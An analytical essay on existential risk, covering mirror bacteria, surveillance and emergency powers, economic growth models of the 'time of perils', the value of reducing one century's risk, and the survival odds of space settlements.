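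A pandemic that killed 1% of humanity would kill about 80 million people without threatening the species. The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about extinction. Clancy estimated that the experts' forecasts implied a yearly risk of death from these new biological dangers 20 times as high as the superforecasters' did, and a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high. If a constant yearly extinction risk gave humanity an even chance of lasting a million years, a risk 140 times as high would give it an even chance of lasting only about 7,000 years.

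Clancy's view of whether faster science is worthwhile depends largely on the same disagreement. If there is no risk to civilisation, the benefits outweigh the harm as long as new dangers add less than roughly 0.15% to yearly mortality, and the forecasts are well below that. In one version of his model, using the experts' extinction forecasts reverses this conclusion for anyone who values the long-term future at more than a hundred years of present welfare. He leans towards the superforecasters, but their record is on short-term questions. The tournament's accuracy prizes cover only questions about 2024 and 2030, so they don't test anyone's judgement about extinction.

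### Mirror life

Scientists have identified one possible black ball, the mirror organism, before anyone has made it. Many of life's molecules have a "handedness", like left and right gloves. Proteins are built almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA twists to the right. A mirror organism would be built from molecules with the opposite handedness.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, they also published a 299-page technical report, and several of them had seen mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal until they analysed the danger.

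Their main worry was that mirror bacteria might evade other living things, which recognise and attack bacteria by the shape of their molecules. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to detect mirror bacteria, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria that escaped from a laboratory could then spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in many kinds of host.

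According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, the group said that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless there is convincing evidence that they would not be exceptionally dangerous, and it asked funders not to support such work. Research on individual mirror molecules could continue, since these cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting medicines.

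Many researchers and funders have since moved in this direction. Nielsen says scientists who had worked on elements of mirror life publicly abandoned that work. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a major funder of science, has said it won't support efforts to create mirror organisms, according to Hindustan Times' *'Mirror life'*. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation had made two grants linked to mirror life. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who helped make the first cell with a synthetic genome, now wants laws to prevent anyone from building mirror life.

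Official bodies took up the issue in 2026. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news, in Russian) says that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of potentially catastrophic consequences from mirror life. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone from creating it, and an international conference met in Singapore on 28 September. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that US government documents now mention mirror organisms and that Presidents Trump and Xi were due to discuss a ban in September, but reports no agreement.

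The main scientific doubt is whether mirror bacteria would thrive. According to kz24.news, British government advisers pointed out that a reversed structure might help bacteria evade the immune system but also make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells. The scientists who gave the warning accept that mirror bacteria would find fewer usable nutrients, but they think a robust strain could overcome this. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, and the evidence falls far short of showing that one would destroy all life. The case for a ban doesn't depend on showing that. Most of the known medical benefits come from mirror molecules, so giving up the organisms would mean losing little, even if the danger is only moderately likely.

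Scientists recognised the danger of mirror life early, since they thought in 2024 that the technology was at least a decade away. Bostrom allows for such early warnings by imagining that the balls in the urn have textures that give a clue to their colour. But a ban on mirror life has to hold for as long as the danger lasts. If the chance that somebody breaks it is 0.1% a year, it has only a 37% chance of holding for a thousand years. The ban is much more useful if people develop defences while it holds.

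### The danger of too much control

The measures that might reduce such risks to nearly zero could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. A government that could watch everyone and overrule every state might be able to make its oppression permanent.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that fear of extinction is an ideal excuse for seizing power. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergencies to strengthen their authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it came to support a large surveillance network. During the Cold War, the nuclear threat justified giving the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity.

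They doubt that surveillance would work anyway. They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and they note that those who build the most dangerous technologies are often the armed forces, large companies and powerful states that also control the surveillance. The first point is weaker against Bostrom's imagined system, which would watch people far more closely than any existing one. The second is harder to answer, because cameras worn by citizens would not restrain a government's own weapons laboratory.

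In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Nathan Sears's proposal for a security policy for humanity as a whole by objecting to the idea of security itself. They argue that a threat is direct and near, whereas a risk may be distant and uncertain, so emergency measures against risks can spread without any clear end. Somebody must also decide what humanity's interests are, and they fear that a global security elite would present the interests of the most powerful states as everyone's.

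Bostrom accepts much of this. He says that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow an alternative. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers overall. He mainly argues that a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, while a black ball might leave only days or hours to respond. A state could therefore build the system in advance without fully using it, and require several independent parties to agree before anyone could see the data. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, if the alternative is a worse one built in a panic.

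This is a reasonable answer for a single emergency, but it is less convincing over very long periods. If such a system had a 0.1% chance per century of becoming a permanent tyranny, the risk over a thousand years would be about 1%, which might be worth accepting to guard against an easily made pathogen. Over 100,000 years it would be 63%. If the vulnerability were permanent, people would need the system for as long as they hoped to survive, so the risk of tyranny would have to be negligible too.

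Cremer and Kemp would rather ban or pause dangerous technologies, with citizens' assemblies helping to decide which risks to take. They point to the 1976 convention against environmental modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research on weather weapons. They also dispute Ord's claim that natural hazards would be sure to destroy a civilisation that gave up further technology, since people could develop defences against asteroids and volcanoes without inventing everything else. Bostrom also supports limits on particular technologies. His main disagreement with Cremer and Kemp is about whether such limits could contain a danger that almost anyone could create.

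For now, most biological dangers can be addressed without monitoring everyone. Bostrom suggests background checks for people who work in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. Creating mirror life would take large investments and major technical advances, so a ban could focus on relatively few laboratories and funders. These measures will become less effective if the work gets cheaper and easier. Clancy notes that the main barrier to biological weapons has been specialist skill rather than access to materials, and that AI could lower this barrier greatly.

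## Whether a richer society drives the risk down

Defences against pathogens, asteroids and nuclear accidents cost money, and rich societies have more to spend. Some economists therefore expect existential risk to fall as people grow richer, even if new technology created most of the risk. Their models are the most detailed argument for the time of perils hypothesis, the view that risk is high now but will later become very low. An older argument for the hypothesis relies on humanity becoming wiser.

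### The hope of wisdom

The astronomer Carl Sagan named the time of perils in his 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot*. He imagined many planets on which intelligent life discovers science and suddenly gains the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come through safely, while others perish. Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise, and Ord quotes him on this in *The Precipice*.

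Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that neither of them explains what this wisdom consists of, why people should expect much more of it, or how it would lower the risk far enough. Lowering the risk from 20% per century to 0.1% would take a 200-fold reduction. Bostrom once wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad replies that these are moderate and familiar trends, which could hardly have such a large effect.

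Ord develops the argument further, treating humanity as a single agent that is still immature and could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad examines unity and patience. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety, whereas a single country cares mainly about its own. But for a country with 5% of the world's people, unity would make existential risk at most twenty times as important. As for patience, some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, but voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they were.

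Thorstad's twentyfold limit covers only how much people would care about the risk. A united world would also have no rival states to deter, so it would have little reason to keep nuclear weapons. Unity could remove some dangers, but this doesn't explain why humanity would unite. The economic argument doesn't need to explain that, because it requires people to become richer rather than wiser.

### Why richer people buy more safety

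The argument began with pollution. Some economists think that pollution rises while a country industrialises and falls once the country is rich enough. They call this upside-down U the environmental Kuznets curve. Thorstad notes that few people expect this effect to prevent serious harm from climate change, though it may be enough to prevent the most extreme warming.

Rich people might spend a larger share of their income on safety for two reasons. An extra dollar is worth less to them, so they sacrifice less by giving it up. They also have more to lose, because their lives are better.

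Economists often describe the first effect with a number γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. When γ is 2, a year of life with consumption C has the value 1 − 1/C, where C = 1 is the level at which life is only just worth living. At C = 5, a year of life is worth 20 units of consumption, or four years of consumption at that level. If consumption doubles to 10, a year of life is worth 90 units, or nine years of consumption at the new level. The person will then pay four and a half times as much as before for the same reduction in the risk of death.

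In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a working paper of 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to the survival of civilisation. In his model, some people produce ordinary consumption goods and others produce safety. Better technology makes both groups more productive, and researchers can work on either kind. The hazard rate at any time is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety, and δ̄ is a constant that sets the general level of danger. The exponent ε determines how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β how strongly safety lowers it.

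Suppose ε and β are both 1. If an economy doubles its output of both goods, the hazard rate doesn't change. If it doubles consumption and triples safety, the hazard rate drops by a third. If ε is 1.2 and β is still 1, doubling both goods raises the hazard rate by about 15%, so a larger economy is more dangerous unless people shift work from consumption to safety.

While people are poor, they mostly want more consumption and put few workers into safety, so the risk rises. Once they are rich enough, they move workers and researchers into safety quickly enough for the risk to fall. The risk therefore follows an existential risk Kuznets curve, whose hump is the time of perils.

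According to Thorstad, Aschenbrenner proved that the risk can fall fast enough to leave a chance of surviving forever if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough and consumption doesn't raise the risk much faster than safety lowers it. Aschenbrenner also warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if larger economies are much more dangerous and research runs into rapidly diminishing returns.

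### Why standing still is unsafe

Aschenbrenner argued in *Securing posterity*, an essay for a general audience in Works in Progress, that stopping growth would not be safer, even if growth raises the risk at first. He reasoned that a civilisation that stopped growing during the time of perils would keep the weapons it already had, and one of them would eventually destroy it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) formalised this argument with a very simple model in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a new paper that reuses the title of an earlier one. In the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which rises steadily. The total risk from any level is therefore the hazard rate at that level multiplied by the time civilisation spends there.

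For example, suppose that technology has to pass through a dangerous period with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, and that almost no risk remains afterwards. If the period lasts 200 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 18%. If people develop technology twice as fast, the period lasts 100 years and the chance is about 10%. If they stop halfway, the annual risk continues indefinitely and catastrophe is eventually certain.

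Faster progress can also raise next year's hazard rate, so it may look like a mistake at the time, but in this model it still improves the odds of surviving over the whole future. If the hazard rate instead never falls towards zero at any level of technology, catastrophe is certain however fast progress is, so faster progress cannot make it more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider sending the world back to 1924. The risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one standoff would presumably end in disaster.

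This reasoning depends on an endless future. Over a limited period, stopping at a given level of technology can be safe enough if the risk there is very low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten the expected life of a civilisation that is doomed anyway. The case against stopping is therefore strong only if the present risk is too high for the period people care about.

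The model also requires every kind of technology to speed up equally. If people sped up pathogen engineering but not vaccine development, they would follow a different and more dangerous path. The model also gives no reason to think that later levels of technology are safer.

### A planner who pays for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore added policy to the model. As *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes, they replaced the separate safety goods of the 2020 paper with a single choice, the share of possible consumption that society gives up to reduce the risk. If A is the most that technology would allow people to consume and x is the share they do consume, then

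C = A × x and δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

The exponent α measures how much more dangerous better technology is, and β measures how much the risk falls when people give up consumption. Better technology always raises the risk if x stays the same. A single planner chooses x at each moment to give people the best future on balance. The planner may care much less about later generations than about the present one.

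At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor and the future is not yet worth much. The hazard rate therefore rises with technology. From some date onwards, the planner keeps the following balance:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v.

The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a small percentage. The right side is the resulting harm, which depends on the hazard rate δ and on v, the value of civilisation's whole future. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can become, so v eventually stops growing. The left side keeps shrinking as people get richer, so the planner has to lower δ to keep the two sides equal.

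| Value of γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Above zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time | Zero |
| Below 1 | Settles at a constant level | Zero |

In the middle row the risk falls too slowly, as in the earlier example where each century's risk is one in six divided by the century's number. If γ is below 1, the value of the future keeps growing, but so does the benefit of extra consumption, and the planner never finds it worthwhile to reduce the risk further. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies that put γ above 1.

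They also ran a simulation with γ at 1.5 and technology growing by 2% a year. They started it in 1949, when the superpowers could first have fought a nuclear war, and chose the other figures so that the risk is about 0.1% a year today. The risk rises for about another 25 years, to a peak of almost 0.2% a year, and then declines. From today, the chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe is about 65%. Suddenly moving technology forward by ten years would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not a forecast.

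The planner eventually gives up most of the consumption that technology makes possible. At the simulation's long-run rates, technology allows 2% more consumption every year, but actual consumption grows by only 0.8%. After three centuries at these rates, people would consume about eleven times as much as at the start, but only about 3% of what their technology could provide. The rest would be spent on safety or never produced because of bans. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology, since growth helps in their model partly by bringing severe regulation sooner.

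### How fast to go

So far, this section has treated the danger as coming from having a technology. It may instead come from inventing one, as with Bostrom's urn. If each invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, the speed of invention doesn't change the total risk. Faster invention raises the risk if rushing makes each step more dangerous, but it can lower the risk if people can test several inventions under the same precautions.

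Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, protects against an escape whether there is one laboratory or twenty, but every laboratory needs its own protective suits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model gives too much weight to precautions like monitoring, and they conclude only that the effect of speed on the risk from inventing is ambiguous.

Most real technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. Suppose civilisation must pass through a dangerous period that lasts 100 years at 2% growth, after which the risk is zero. During this period, it faces a standing risk of 0.1% a year. Inventing new technology adds another 0.1% a year at 2% growth, and this added risk quadruples whenever growth doubles.

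| Growth per year | Years in danger | Total standing risk | Total risk from inventing | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No end | No limit | None | 0% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 40% | 2.5% | 65% |
| 1% | 200 | 20% | 5% | 78% |
| 2% | 100 | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 4% | 50 | 5% | 20% | 78% |
| 8% | 25 | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |

(The totals are summed yearly rates, so the chance of survival is e to the power of minus their sum.)

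The safest speed here is 2% a year. If the standing risk were four times as high, the safest speed would be 4%. With no standing risk, slower would always be safer, so it would be safest to stop.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result, in the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, is that this safest speed is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below it, faster growth improves both consumption and the odds of survival. The safest speed stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all", as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the revised paper. The safest speed can still be finite if faster experimentation makes inventing disproportionately dangerous.

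The commentary's conclusion that slower progress is safer only in extremely narrow conditions is too strong. In the table, slowing down from 8% or 4% growth improves the odds, and nobody has measured whether the world is growing faster or slower than the safest speed. If the safest speed is positive, stopping completely isn't the safest choice, but present growth isn't necessarily too slow. The safest speed also applies to growth as a whole, so it is little help in judging a pause in one especially dangerous line of research.

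The economist Chad Jones has studied how much existential risk people should accept in return for growth, rather than how to minimise that risk. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, each new technology carries a chance of disaster, and if γ is above 1, the planner eventually stops inventing. The same preferences lead to endless growth in a model where growth makes it easier to lower the risk, but to a permanent halt in Jones's model, where more inventions only mean more risk.

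Jones examined the same trade-off in a later paper on AI. According to Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, he found that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. In the earlier example, where γ is 2, a year of life at C = 5 is worth 0.8, and no amount of wealth can raise that above 1. A person should therefore refuse any gamble for unlimited wealth that carries more than a 20% risk of death. If γ is 3 and a year of life is still worth four years' consumption, the limit is 11%. If γ is 1, enough wealth would justify almost any risk.

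Jones makes an exception for technology that lengthens lives. People who care only about their own expected years of life would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death to double the years they have left. But extinction also prevents all later generations from living, and this calculation leaves them out. A risk that everyone alive would accept could still be far too high if civilisation is to last a million years.

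### Technology, consumption and safety that money cannot buy

Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument among the best for the time of perils, but he raises several objections to the 2020 version. In that model, consumption drives the risk, which makes sense for climate change, where people cause harm by burning fuel. But those who think the total risk is high worry mainly about engineered pathogens and AI, which become more dangerous as technology advances, whether or not people consume more.

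One reply is that knowledge does no harm until someone uses it. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, one of a series of posts on the 2020 paper, notes that a civilisation could know how to build nuclear weapons and never build any. Its writer calls this a speculative judgement and is unsure whether nuclear weapons are much like consumption goods. They don't seem to be, and neither does a pathogen that escapes from a research laboratory before anyone has made a product from it.

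The later paper deals with this objection more directly by letting the hazard rate rise with technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. They seem to be right about this, because in the model the risk can still rise and then fall even though every advance in technology is dangerous by itself.

Thorstad also doubts that more work on safety always reduces risk. Protecting against some dangers requires new technology that may itself be dangerous, such as technology for deflecting asteroids. The later model addresses this only by assuming that β is greater than α, which means that people who keep their consumption constant and spend all further gains on safety can always bring the risk down. If β is smaller, they can avoid catastrophe only by cutting their consumption towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner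 describe as the destruction of civilisation by other means.

Nobody has measured α and β, and they may differ between dangers. More money can probably buy almost any level of safety from asteroids, but whether it could buy protection from a weapon that anyone could make at home is much less clear. The more relevant evidence is therefore the cost of protection against each danger, and we can learn little about that from a record of growing wealth. If there is one danger that money cannot reduce, the total risk cannot fall below the risk from that danger.

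### Whether governments would pay enough

Thorstad's remaining objection is that real governments don't behave like the planner. Safety from extinction is a global public good, meaning everyone benefits from it, whoever pays. Each country would like the others to pay, so together they spend too little. Politicians also have short terms, and future generations cannot vote.

The later paper doesn't remove this problem. It allows the planner to have any degree of impatience, which deals with one reason for neglecting the future, but it still assumes a single planner acting for the whole world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner list this among their caveats and mention work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise says that lack of coordination could prevent the risk from falling.

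For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the world in the model sets its policy as if only 5% of the loss counted, as a government might if it cared only about its own citizens and they made up 5% of humanity. With the simulation's other figures unchanged, serious efforts begin about a century later, and the risk peaks at roughly 1.5% a year instead of 0.2%. The chance of surviving forever falls from 65% to about 2%.

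People who ignore most of the loss from a catastrophe still spend more on safety as they get richer. Undersupplying safety by a fixed factor therefore delays the decline in risk rather than preventing it. Even so, nearly all civilisations that undersupply safety in this way would be destroyed during the delay, over the same few centuries. Thorstad thought unity could not do enough by itself, but it would make a huge difference to a civilisation that was also growing.

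Patience lowers risk even more than wealth does in this example. In the long run, making technology ten times as productive lowers the planner's chosen hazard rate by about 37%, while cutting the discount rate to a tenth lowers it by about 84%. The appeal to growth therefore explains the time of perils far better when combined with some appeal to wisdom, though the two are usually presented as rival explanations.

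Policy can also fail in a way that makes growth harmful. In an example from the 2024 paper, protective measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technology. The hazard rate is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows more slowly than 1 + t, the total risk is finite and civilisation may survive. If people speed up technology so that it grows faster than 1 + t, the total risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. This would happen if inventors responded quickly to new opportunities while treaties and regulators took decades to change, however rich everyone was.

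Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, thinks the growth models are consistent with the evidence that societies give more priority to safety over time. Richer countries have safer cars, workplaces and drinking water. But the people who pay for those improvements get most of the benefit and can see the accidents they want to prevent. Neither is true of extinction, so this evidence suggests that people want more safety as they get richer, but not that governments will work together to provide it.

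### How much growth the decline needs

Even with a perfect planner, the risk in the simulation falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve. If technology stopped improving 500 years after the peak, the risk would stay at about 1.9% per century, and civilisation would last about another 5,000 years on average.

Growth would have to continue for about 1,900 years after the peak to give even odds of lasting a million years. By then technology would allow roughly 3 × 10^16 times as much consumption as at the peak, though people would actually consume a few million times as much. The economy cannot grow like this for very long if each unit of output needs some minimum of material and energy. The decline would be faster, about 0.7% a year, if γ were 2 instead of 1.5.

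Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that civilisation could survive indefinitely even if technology grew more slowly than exponentially, as a power of time, but with their simulation's figures that power has to be above five. Technology would have to become more than 32 times as productive every time civilisation doubled its age, for ever. Growth may therefore greatly reduce the risk, but it probably cannot make the risk negligible over millions of years unless people also find cheaper ways to stay safe.

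### What one century's effort is worth

If the time of perils never ends, reducing this century's risk is worth less than many people suppose. Thorstad shows this with a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), an earlier version of the same argument. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and the risk of extinction is r in each. The expected value of the future is then

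v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and cannot affect later centuries, the effort is worth fv, whatever r is. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk, but the future being protected is correspondingly shorter. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century.

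Thorstad then considers two ways the effort could be worth more. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the second is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, a 10% reduction in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when r is 20% and 50v when r is 0.2%. If every century is instead worth v, but people could reduce the risk in all of them, then at a starting risk of 20% a 10% reduction would be worth only five ninths of v, and a 90% reduction would be worth 45v.

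The value becomes large if the danger ends soon. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level. A reduction of this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe,

where V_safe is the value of a future that starts at the lower risk. The first part is never worth more than one century. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. Thorstad's results for a 10% reduction, when the present risk is 20% per century, include the following values, in centuries.

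| Risk per century after the danger ends | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 |

The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1% and two dangerous centuries, but his formula and table give 16. The figure of 160 is for a later risk of 0.01%. The slip doesn't change the pattern his argument relies on, which is that the effort is very valuable if the danger is short and the later risk is tiny, but loses most of its value if either condition fails.

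He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first day, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad's conclusion is about how much reducing one century's risk is worth, given a view about later centuries. He argues that people who think today's risk is very high need the time of perils hypothesis if they also claim that reducing that risk has astronomical value. This doesn't show that the hypothesis is false or that long-term survival is impossible. He finds the arguments from wisdom and growth inconclusive, doubts that settling other planets would help soon enough, and leaves aside the argument that AI could end the danger.

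One reply is that people needn't be confident in the hypothesis. If somebody gives a 10% probability to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and a 90% probability to a risk of 20% forever, the 10% reduction in risk is worth about 16 centuries on average. Nearly all of this comes from the less likely case, just as a modest probability of a very safe future dominates forecasts of survival. Thorstad could still answer that the probability should be far below 10%, so the dispute depends on the evidence for a large and early drop in risk.

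Another response is to change the model's assumptions about what people can affect. Muñoz Morán extended the model for Rethink Priorities to include more varied patterns of risk and value growth, and reductions in risk that last for different lengths of time. How long a reduction lasts matters greatly even in Thorstad's own formula. If the risk is 20% per century for five centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 8 centuries. Ending the dangerous period one century earlier is worth about 80. Lowering the later risk from 0.1% to 0.01% is worth about 2,900, even though humanity would have only a one-in-three chance of surviving long enough to benefit.

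## Settlements beyond Earth

Everyone currently lives on one planet. If people founded self-sufficient settlements elsewhere and a disaster destroyed one, the others could replace it. Civilisation might then last even if every settlement remained at fairly high risk. This is the strongest apparent exception to the claim that long-term survival requires negligible risk.

### A population of settlements

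The simplest model of this is a birth-death process, in which each settlement founds new ones at an average rate b and dies at an average rate d, whatever happens to the others. If b is 2 and d is 1 per thousand years, a settlement lasts a thousand years and founds two others, on average.

Let q be the chance that a line starting from one settlement eventually dies out. The first event in its history is either the settlement's death, with probability d/(b + d), or the founding of a second one, with probability b/(b + d). After a founding there are two independent lines, and the chance that both die out is q². Therefore

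q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q².

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. If b is greater than d, the correct solution is d/b, the smaller one, because the chance of having died out starts at zero, rises with time and can never exceed d/b. The line from one settlement therefore has a chance of 1 − d/b of never dying out.

With the rates above, that chance is 50%. Ten settlements die out only if all ten lines do, so the chance that at least one line lasts forever is 1 − (1/2)^10, or 99.9%. A planet with the same death rate and no settlements would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting even 10,000 years.

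Lines that die out usually do so early. A line that starts with one settlement has a 39% chance of dying out within a thousand years and a 49% chance within three thousand. A line that survives for five thousand years contains about 300 settlements on average by then and has a 99.7% chance of never dying out.

Each settlement still has roughly a 10% chance of dying out in any century, but the chance that all of them die out falls so fast that its sum over all future centuries is finite. The model is therefore consistent with the requirement that total extinction risk be finite, and contradicts only the idea that every settlement must be safe.

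The exception applies only if settlements more than replace themselves. When the founding rate b is no higher than the loss rate d, the settlements are certain to die out eventually. If each settlement founds an average of 1.01 others before it dies out, the chance of lasting forever is 1% starting with one settlement and 63% starting with a hundred. Outposts that depend on Earth don't count, since a Mars base that needed spare parts from Earth would fail soon after Earth did.

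Ord noted in an online discussion that the number of settlements can grow much more slowly, only logarithmically, if survivors quickly rebuild whatever they lose. Suppose that each settlement independently has a 10% chance of failing in a given century and that survivors replace every loss before the next century begins. The chance that n settlements all fail in the same century is 0.1 to the power n. If the civilisation adds two settlements each time its age grows tenfold, the sum of these chances over all centuries is finite, so it has some chance of surviving forever. It would need only 8 settlements after a million years and 14 after a billion. If it adds only one each time, the sum grows without limit and eventual extinction is certain.

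### When room runs out

The number of settlements cannot keep doubling at a steady rate forever, because settlers will eventually run short of places to go. Even if they travel at the speed of light, the volume of space they can reach grows only with the cube of time.

Suppose there are K habitable sites, and expeditions choose among them at random but fail if the site is already occupied. If each settlement sends expeditions at rate b and n sites are occupied, each settlement founds new ones at rate b(1 − n/K). If each settlement is lost at rate d, losses and foundings balance when n = K(1 − d/b), which is half the sites if b is 2 and d is 1. If a bad century empties many sites, the survivors' expeditions succeed more often, and the number of settlements recovers toward this dynamic equilibrium.

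Given unlimited time, a civilisation with a fixed number of sites is certain to go extinct, because there is always some chance that all its settlements die before anyone can replace them. Starting from equilibrium, the average time to extinction is about 13,000 years with 10 sites, 12 million with 50 and 130 billion with 100. Every ten extra sites multiply the civilisation's expected life roughly sixfold, even though the risk to each settlement stays the same. On a single planet, people must cut the risk about tenfold to last ten times as long.

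### Disasters that reach everyone

All of this assumes that settlements die independently. There may also be a common-cause risk, an event that kills them all at once. If such events occur at a constant rate c, the chance of avoiding one over a time T is e^(−cT), and no number of settlements can raise the survival probability above that. The table shows the chance of lasting a million years, starting from equilibrium with the same founding and death rates.

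| Habitable sites | No common-cause risk | 0.001% per century | 0.01% per century | 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | practically nil | practically nil | practically nil | practically nil |
| 50 | 92% | 83% | 34% | 0.004% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

Beyond about a hundred settlements, adding more hardly improves the chance of survival. For a civilisation to have an even chance of lasting a million years, no more than about one in 1,400 of the disasters that destroy a given settlement could be of a kind that destroys them all. Risks that could destroy every settlement must therefore still be negligible, but the civilisation could tolerate local disasters that would be intolerable if it were confined to a single planet.

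Distance alone doesn't make settlements independent. If they all run the same software or grow the same strain of wheat, one hidden fault could ruin them all.

### Which risks settlements would share

Sagan thought that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring". The astronomer Milan Ćirković went further and argued that settling space is the only viable way for humanity to survive long term. Thorstad reports both views in *High risk, low reward* and agrees that settlement would greatly reduce natural risks, since asteroids or huge eruptions are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. Settlement might also help with climate change.

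Natural hazards account for very little of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk this century, and engineered pathogens and AI might spread beyond one planet. Thorstad asks whether people who could design a disease that killed everyone on Earth would be unable to get it to Mars. His question is a good one about deliberate attacks, but an accidental outbreak would be less likely to reach Mars, because the voyage takes months and a fast-acting disease would probably be noticed on the way.

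Ćirković points out that, if nothing travels faster than light, settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from one of them. Thorstad replies that humanity won't spread that far for many millennia, which is too late to support the view that the present danger will end soon. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving even 2,000 years is under 3%.

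This is an objection to settlement as a quick escape, but it doesn't show that settlement is useless to a civilisation that has already lowered its risk by other means. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer", because reducing one risk or another won't solve the problem.

Thorstad cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres among those who think settlement could also increase existential risk, for example by contributing to military conflict. Such conflict is plausible within the Solar System, since people who can move asteroids can aim them at one another. But if there were a thousand settled planets, a war that destroyed two of them would be a local disaster. War would be a common-cause risk only if somebody had a weapon that could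 reach every settlement.

### Stone's argument

Jordan Stone, who studies earth science at Imperial College London, thinks that such weapons may be possible and that settling the galaxy would make it almost inevitable that someone would use one. Stone made this argument in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay posted online in June 2025.

The essay sorts dangers by how far they reach. Asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war threaten a single planet, while exploding stars threaten several neighbouring systems at most. A civilisation can survive both kinds by spreading far enough. Stone then lists dangers that could destroy a civilisation of any size, and guesses whether each is possible and whether it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened.

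| Danger | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation | Depends on speculative physics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | No |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | No |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | No |
| Collapse of society or loss of its values | 10% | 100% | No |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | Yes |
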